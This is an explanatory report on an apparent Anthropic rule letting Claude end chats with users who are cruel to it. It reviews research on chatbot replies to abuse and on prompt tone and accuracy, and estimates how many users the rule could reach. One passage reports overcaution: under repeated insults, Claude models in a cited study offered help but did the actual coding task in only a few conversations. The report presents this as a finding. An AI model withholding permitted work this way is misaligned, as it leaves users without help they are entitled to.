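Changing the subject made by far the biggest difference. A typical reply was "I'd rather not talk about that. So, who's your favorite musician?" When the reply didn't change the subject, nearly everyone offended again, usually in their next remark, and most of the few who didn't left at once. When it did, those who stopped offending chatted for about 13 more turns on average.

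So the polite refusals that crowd workers had rated highly in 2019 were nearly useless by themselves. Asking for a reason was slightly worse, since it invited people to repeat the insult. Expressing sympathy and using the person's name had small effects. The result for names is less certain because the chatbot could use a name only if the user had given one, and people who introduce themselves may behave better anyway.

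Li and colleagues worried that if a chatbot just changes the subject, people could learn that nobody minds their abuse. But in their own data, pointing out that a remark was inappropriate and then changing the subject worked about as well as changing the subject alone, which suggests that a chatbot can object without making things worse.

These results may not carry over to Claude. More than half of the offensive remarks were sexual, which the researchers thought might be due to Alexa's default female voice, and the chatbot used scripted replies from 2020. A question about music is also a better response to someone who is bored and wants a reaction than to someone who wants a spreadsheet fixed. The experiment didn't follow people after the conversation ended, so it can't show whether they came back the next day and were offensive again.

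The evidence for lasting change is weak. Among the 893 Reddit users in *Taming Toxic Talk*, those who talked to a chatbot posted no less abuse over the following month than a control group. That study measured abuse of other people, not of chatbots. It remains unclear whether manners learned with chatbots carry over to people, according to the review *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*.

### Do rude prompts get better answers?

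*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025), a study from Pennsylvania State University, is the best-known evidence that rudeness works. The researchers wrote 50 multiple-choice questions, on subjects such as mathematics, science and history, in five tones each. The neutral version was just the question. A very polite version began "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one began "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" They ran all 250 prompts ten times on GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT.

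GPT-4o did better as prompts got ruder. But Dobariya and Kumar (2026) repeated the test in February 2026 for a longer paper, also called *Mind Your Tone*, and the pattern had disappeared.

| Tone | Accuracy in the 2025 paper | Accuracy in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% |

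The gap between very polite and very rude prompts fell from four points to 0.4. OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o in the meantime, but the original result was also weaker than it looked. It easily passed a test of statistical significance because GPT-4o scored about the same in every run. That test can rule out luck in a particular run but not luck in the choice of questions, and four points is two questions out of 50. If tone made no difference on average and exactly two answers changed, both would change in the same direction half the time.

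Another problem is that ChatGPT wrote both the questions and the answer key. If two of its answers were wrong, the resulting error could be as large as the whole effect.

By contrast, an earlier study by Yin and colleagues (2024) found that impolite prompts often made models less accurate, and that extra politeness didn't reliably help. Dobariya and Kumar note that the drop in accuracy was clearest for older models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 2, and for the rudest prompt, which called the model a scumbag. GPT-4 scored 76.5% with the rudest of eight prompts and 75.8% with the politest. The two studies therefore disagree less than their main findings suggest, especially since the insults in the Penn State study were milder.

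For their 2026 paper, Dobariya and Kumar also used 570 questions from MMLU, a standard test covering 57 subjects. They added flattery and threats, such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you."

| Model | Flattering | Polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8% | 89.9% | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
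| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5% | 73.0% | 70.9% | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.1% | 81.1% | 82.4% | 78.0% | 71.2% |

Tone hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Compared with a neutral prompt, a threatening one raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 1.3 points and lowered GPT-4o's by two. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and GPT-5-nano, which are small, cheap models, lost about four points when the prompt was very rude, and seven and 11 points respectively when it was threatening. These losses are too large to blame on two unlucky questions, since 11 points is more than 60 of the 570 questions.

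Hostility may not be the reason, though, because flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's performance even more than threats did. The flattering and threatening openings were also longer than the others, so a small model may do worse when several sentences of irrelevant text come before a question. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone changes how much reasoning a model does before answering, but they describe this as speculation.

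Other researchers have also found small or inconsistent effects:

- *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) put 570 questions to GPT-4o ten times in each tone. Accuracy was 88.7% for polite prompts and 89.0% for rude ones, a difference of about two questions. Rude prompts did better in seven of the ten runs, and a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.
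- *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared prompts in different tones on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Very rude prompts generally did slightly worse, but the difference was statistically significant only for some humanities subjects, and Gemini was barely affected.
- *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) tested five models in English, Hindi and Spanish, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The effect of politeness depended on the model, the language and the tone of the earlier conversation. Llama 3 was the most sensitive, with a range of 11.5%.

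A user who wants better answers therefore has little reason to be either rude or polite. However, most of these models are more than a year old, and only one of the comparisons includes Claude. The results also apply better to exam questions than to the long coding sessions in which many people lose their temper.

### Why rude users can still end up with worse results

Searchable found that chatbots fixed fewer problems for users who swore. This is consistent with the experiments, because those users may have had harder problems or given the chatbot less information, and the experiments ruled out both. Dobariya and Kumar used the same questions in every tone and put each insult before a complete question, so their experiment couldn't detect the harm done by leaving information out.

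Repeated abuse may also directly reduce the help users get. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* tested eight models in July 2026, each in 48 conversations that began with an ordinary request, such as help with code, and became more abusive over five messages. By the fifth message, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 still offered to help in all 48, but Opus 4.8 did any work on the task in only eight and Fable 5 in only seven. GPT-5.5 did some work in 38 and Grok 4.5 in 44. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped helping in 24 and did not offer to resume.

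The method may explain part of this. The AI models that judged the replies were given only the last message and the reply to it, and a message that is mostly abuse may contain little to help with. Still, if someone insults Claude five times in a row, it may well ask them to be more polite instead of providing the code. One angry message is much less risky. None of the eight models stopped helping entirely in the first three messages, which included frustration and a first insult.

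Tone could therefore matter in a long argument even if it has no effect on a single exam question. To measure its effect, researchers would need to take real conversations in which a chatbot has just made a mistake, randomly add either a calm or an abusive version of the same correction, and compare how often the chatbot fixes the problem.

### What this means for the cruelty rule

If errors cause most everyday swearing, people should swear less at more accurate models. That could reduce the share of users who ever swear at a chatbot while hardly changing the number who break Anthropic's rule, because people who torment Claude for fun would do so even if it made no mistakes. The Alexa users are better evidence of how such people behave, and about half of them stopped, at least for that conversation, when the chatbot changed the subject. Claude is supposed to try something similar before it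 ends a chat, so the evidence for that step is reasonably good.

There is much less evidence for closing the chat. The closest test involved Shelly, a robot tortoise built by Ku, Choi and colleagues (2018). When a child hit Shelly, it pulled its head and limbs into its shell and stopped playing for a while. If the pause was the right length, children hit the robot less and stayed interested in it. IEEE Spectrum's *Robotic Tortoise Helps Kids to Learn* describes Shelly as big enough for five to seven children to play with at once, so one child's slap could stop the game for everyone, which gave the others a reason to object.

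A Claude user is usually alone and can open a new chat immediately. Losing a conversation may annoy someone who was working in it, but someone who was only there to be cruel loses little and might even see the closed chat as a victory. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* used scripted insults, so it can't show how real people react when a model withdraws. To find out, Anthropic could randomly close some abusive chats and change the subject in others, then compare how much abuse the two groups of accounts sent over the following month.

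## How many Claude users the rule could reach

About 16 million adults in the United States use Claude, and perhaps 5 million of them have sworn at or insulted a chatbot in the past year. Far fewer are cruel to Claude for so long, and with so little purpose, that they break Anthropic's rule. Nobody has published a count of those people, but under plausible assumptions Anthropic would notice between 500 and 50,000 of them in a year.

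The numbers behind that range vary widely in quality, so each one below has a label. Measured numbers come from a survey or count. Inferred numbers come from applying measured ones to a somewhat different group. Assumed numbers are guesses.

### How many Americans use Claude

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults which chatbots they ever use. Only 6% named Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT and 24% for Gemini. The US has about 267 million adults, so 6% is about 16 million people. Because of rounding, the share could be from 5.5% to 6.5%, or 14.7 to 17.4 million people, and sampling error widens that range a little.

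Epoch AI, a research group, got lower figures from three surveys it ran with the polling company Ipsos in March and April.

| Survey in 2026 | What people reported | Share of US adults | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | Ever use Claude | 6% | 16.0 million |
| Epoch AI and Ipsos, 3–5 March | Used Claude in the past week | 3.0% (2.4–3.6%) | 8.0 million |
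| Epoch AI and Ipsos, 13–15 March | Used Claude in the past week | 4.4% (3.7–5.2%) | 11.7 million |
| Epoch AI and Ipsos, 3–5 April | Used Claude in the past week | 4.3% (3.4–5.4%) | 11.5 million |

The ranges in brackets are 90% confidence intervals. Most of the difference between the two sources probably comes from what they asked. Pew asked whether people ever use Claude and Epoch AI asked about use in a given week, so someone who asks Claude to tidy up a résumé twice a year counts in Pew's figure but would rarely count in Epoch AI's. If both are right, between half and three-quarters of the people who ever use Claude use it in a given week.

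The jump in mid-March is less certain. Claude was the only service in the surveys with a statistically significant upward trend, but that trend is based on three surveys in about a month, and it is no longer significant after correcting for the ten services tested. Each wave included only about 50 to 90 people who had used Claude, so careless answers could affect the result. In the first wave, Epoch AI excluded 25 people, about two-fifths as many as had used Claude, because they claimed to use or subscribe to "Clarity AI", a service that doesn't exist.

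EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecasts that 5.4% of US internet users will use Claude weekly in 2026. This is a little above Epoch AI's results, but it is a forecast and covers internet users rather than adults.

Pew's 6% is the better starting point for an upper estimate, since the rule applies equally to people who use Claude once a year and people who use it daily. Weekly users are more likely to have the time and habit for sustained abuse, though, and starting from 4.3% instead would lower every later result by a bit more than a quarter. These surveys were seven to nine months old when the rule took effect. If the number of users has doubled since the surveys, the results should double too.

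### Who else the rule covers

The rule covers more people than the US adults who know they use Claude. It also applies to users in other countries and to people who use Claude through another company's product, who may not know to mention Claude in a survey. Anthropic's policy also has guidelines for products that serve minors, who are too young for Pew's survey.

Business use is a large part of what the surveys could miss. According to EMARKETER, enterprise clients make up 80% of Anthropic's business. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000, citing the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed on 26 October, ahead of its stock-market listing.

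It is hard to estimate how many people the 11,900 customers represent, because one might be an engineering firm with a hundred employees on Claude and another a retailer with a million shoppers using its chatbot. Rijo also reports that users of Claude's enterprise plan who don't write code cost under $75 a month on average. At that price, $100,000 a year would pay for at least 111 people, and 11,900 such customers would have at least 1.3 million between them. But much of the spending may be for coding or for running Claude inside other products, and many of those employees would already be in Pew's 6%.

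A worldwide estimate would need a worldwide count of users. If we assume that US adults make up a quarter of Claude users, every result below would be four times as large worldwide, though people in other countries may swear at chatbots more or less than Americans do.

### From 16 million users to 5 million who swear

The next step applies Searchable's figure, that 33% of American chatbot users swore at or insulted a chatbot within a year, to Claude's users.

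| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US adults | 267 million | Measured |
| Share who ever use Claude | 6% | Measured, in February 2026 |
| US adults who use Claude | 16 million | Inferred |
| Chatbot users who swore at or insulted one in a year | 33% | Measured, apparently among volunteers |
| Claude users who did the same | 5.3 million | Inferred, if Claude users are typical |

The estimate in the last line is less reliable than it looks, because the 33% covers people who swore at ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and many people use more than one chatbot. Pew's shares for seven chatbots add up to 116% of adults, but only 49% of adults use chatbots at all, so the average chatbot user uses about 2.4 of the seven. A Claude user who has sworn at ChatGPT but never at Claude is still counted in the 5.3 million.

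The figure could also be too low. Claude is popular with programmers, who may use it all day, and heavy users have more chances to lose their temper. The figure may also leave out people who are cruel calmly and without swearing, so it is only a rough upper limit on the number who could have broken the rule.

### Applying the rule's conditions

Anthropic can act under the cruelty rule only if the hostility is aimed at Claude, sustained, and needless, and if Anthropic or Claude notices it. There is no good measurement of how many people each of these conditions excludes.

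**Aimed at Claude.** This condition excludes people who swore only at another chatbot and people whose profanity wasn't aimed at any chatbot. The second group was large in Zeng and colleagues' study, but Searchable may have already excluded them. All the scenarios below assume that half of the 5.3 million people remain.

The policy sets no threshold for **sustained**, so the share of swearers who meet this condition could be large or tiny. The scenarios use shares from one in 100 to one in ten.

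**Needless.** Some people who persist in abuse have a purpose that Anthropic exempts. Most of the hostile messages in Searchable's study had an understandable trigger, but purposeless cruelty is probably more common among persistently abusive people than among typical swearers. The scenarios put the needless share at one in four, one in five and one in ten.

The scenarios assume that between one in five and four in five violators are detected. Claude can easily notice forty insults in one chat, but if someone spreads them over forty chats, each looks like a brief loss of temper. EconoTimes reports that Claude's optional memory can carry context from one chat to another, which might help, but only for people who use it. Anthropic's Safeguards Team also monitors for violations, though the policy doesn't explain how the team would look for this one.

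Each share in the table applies only to the people left over from the row above. All of these shares are assumed.

| | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude users who swore at or insulted a chatbot | 5.3 million | 5.3 million | 5.3 million |
| Aimed it at Claude | 1 in 2: 2.6 million | 1 in 2: 2.6 million | 1 in 2: 2.6 million |
| Kept it up | 1 in 10: 264,000 | 1 in 50: 53,000 | 1 in 100: 26,000 |
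| Had no discernible purpose | 1 in 4: 66,000 | 1 in 5: 11,000 | 1 in 10: 2,600 |
| Came to notice | 4 in 5: 53,000 | 1 in 2: 5,300 | 1 in 5: 530 |
| Share of the 5.3 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Out of every 30,000 American Claude users, the rule could reach about 100 in the high scenario, ten in the middle one and one in the low one.

The result depends most on the meaning of "sustained", which changes it tenfold between the high and low scenarios. Detection changes it fourfold, and purpose changes it by a factor of two and a half. Choosing between Pew's figure for Claude users and the lowest of Epoch AI's changes it twofold. These ranges are guesses too, but it makes sense that the condition with the least definite threshold has the widest one. Anthropic could narrow that range by publishing a few worked examples of what it counts as sustained.

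Searchable's 33% matters less than its place at the top of the table suggests. If the true figure were 6%, as in Bitkom's German survey, every result would fall by more than four-fifths, but the number of people who torment Claude would be the same. The lower estimate would mostly leave out people who swore once and stopped, so a larger share of those still counted would be persistent.

### Checking the scenarios against real conversations

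The Stanford study's AI labeler marked 0.9% of Claude.ai conversations as rude, which allows a rough check of the scenarios. If 16 million Americans each had 52 conversations a year, the average for ChatGPT users in the Rutgers panel, they would have about 7.5 million rude conversations a year. This estimate assumes that Americans use Claude about as often as the panel used ChatGPT and are about as rude to it as users worldwide.

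If everyone whose cruelty is sustained and needless had 100 abusive conversations a year, or about two a week, the 66,000 people in the high scenario would have 6.6 million, or 88% of all the rude conversations. That share is very hard to believe, because the label also covered users who were merely dismissive or condescending. The share would be 14% in the middle scenario and 3.5% in the low one.

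The high scenario is easier to defend if 20 abusive conversations a year count as "sustained", because its share then falls to 18%. So a high number of violators goes with a loose reading of that word. Anthropic says it has only "extreme cases" in mind, according to CBS News, which makes the middle and low scenarios more likely. A few people could also be cruel in a single very long conversation, but they would barely change the total.

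### How often Claude ends conversations

A count of the chats that Claude closes would be a better test, but Goa found none. Anthropic's assurance that the vast majority of users would never see this happen is too vague to replace a count. It could mean that 1% of the 16 million American users see it, which is 160,000 people, or 0.01%, which is 1,600. Even the high scenario, about one user in 300, is easily consistent with that assurance.

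Anthropic's transparency page has half-yearly totals for banned accounts, appeals and child-safety reports, but none for closed chats. The company also reports on moderation and enforcement for parts of Claude.ai under the European Union's Digital Services Act. The latest of these reports on the page covers May to December 2025, before the rule existed, so the first figures on cruelty could appear in a later one.

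A raw total of closed chats could make the group seem larger than it is, however, because one person can have many chats closed. According to Tech.co's *Claude AI Can Now Terminate Dangerous Interactions*, a user whose chat has ended can edit an earlier message in it to create a new branch, so a persistent bully could have dozens of chats closed. If each of the 5,300 people in the middle scenario had one chat closed a week, the yearly total would be about 276,000.

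The useful figure would be the number of accounts that had chats closed specifically for cruelty, and roughly how many of those had it happen more than once.

A closed chat doesn't prove a violation, because Claude can misjudge a conversation and the policy doesn't mention any human review before a chat closes. Anthropic says that running into a different safeguard, the automatic blocks on some of Claude's answers, "does not by itself indicate a violation".

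### How cruelty compares with the accounts Anthropic already bans

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans. It reported 1.1 million for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 for the following six months (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic Bans Can Hit Teams, APIs and Billing Separately*, an article on the developer site DEV, repeats the company's appeals figures for the last of these periods. The newest numbers are far higher (Anthropic, 2026).

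| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic banned 12.85 million accounts in the year to June 2026, though the published totals aren't broken down by reason. Also banning all 53,000 people in the high scenario would raise that total by 0.4%. Banning the 5,300 in the middle scenario would raise it by 0.04%, and Anthropic banned about that many accounts every two hours in early 2026.

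The comparison is uneven, since the bans are worldwide and the scenarios cover only US adults. But even ten times the high scenario would add only about 4%.

One person can also have many banned accounts, and a spammer could lose thousands. The policy forbids automated account creation and using new accounts to get around a ban, and Anthropic bans people who use Claude from countries where it isn't available. This probably explains how the company could ban 11.4 million accounts in six months when only about 16 million American adults use Claude.

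Fewer people have a chat closed than are covered by the rule, and even fewer lose an account.

| Situation | US adults in a year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by the rule | 16 million, plus those who use Claude without knowing it | Inferred |
| Covered, and swore at or insulted some chatbot | 5.3 million | Inferred |
| Broke the rule and came to notice | 530 to 53,000 | Assumed |
| Had a chat closed | Unknown, and includes people who were not cruel | No data |
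| Lost an account for cruelty | 53 to 5,300, if Anthropic bans one in ten of those it notices | Assumed |

One in ten may well be too high for the last row, since Anthropic would presumably ban only people who continue being cruel after many of their chats have been closed.

The outcomes are less clear for people who use Claude through an employer. The DEV article warns that a whole company can lose access to Claude at once. If Anthropic enforced its ban on cruelty that way, one employee's abusive messages could lock out colleagues who had sent none.

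### Could one in three Americans be in for a surprise?

The headline of Caswell's article can't be literally true. If Anthropic banned every American adult who told Pew they use Claude, it would affect one adult in 17. If it banned only the Claude users who had sworn at or insulted any chatbot in the past year, it would affect one adult in 50. About one in 5,000 adults would break the rule and be noticed in the high scenario, one in 50,000 in the middle one and one in 500,000 in the low one.

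The same article's social media summary is more accurate. It omits the one-in-three figure and refers to a crackdown on "people who abuse Claude".

The headline is defensible if it means only that many of these people "could" be surprised to learn that a company has any rule about how customers treat its software. But that is equally true of Americans who have never sworn at a chatbot, so the one-in-three figure is irrelevant to the claim.

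A better defense is that the policy doesn't exempt ordinary frustration, so someone who curses at Claude every working day can't be sure they're safe. If Anthropic dropped the word "needless", counted everyone in the high scenario who kept up their abuse, and caught them all, the rule would reach 264,000 people, or about one adult in 1,000. That would be a big change in how Anthropic applies the rule, but the share of adults affected would still be more than 300 times smaller than one in three.

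Mistaken bans are the strongest part of the case. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, about eight times the number of people in the middle scenario, though those bans were worldwide and for other reasons. The share of appeals that succeeded also tripled as the number of bans rose sharply. Anthropic may have been banning more accounts by mistake, or it may have become more lenient on appeal. Users appealed only about 3.5% of account bans, so some mistaken bans probably still stand.

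Detecting cruelty could go wrong in the same way, because ordinary swearers far outnumber cruel users. If Claude or Anthropic's monitoring wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the 5.3 million people who swore, it would flag 5,300 people. In the middle scenario, the same number of real violators are noticed, so half of the people flagged would have done nothing the rule prohibits. One of them could be a programmer who had been cursing at a bug all afternoon. In most such cases, the programmer would lose the conversation and have to explain the bug again in a new chat.
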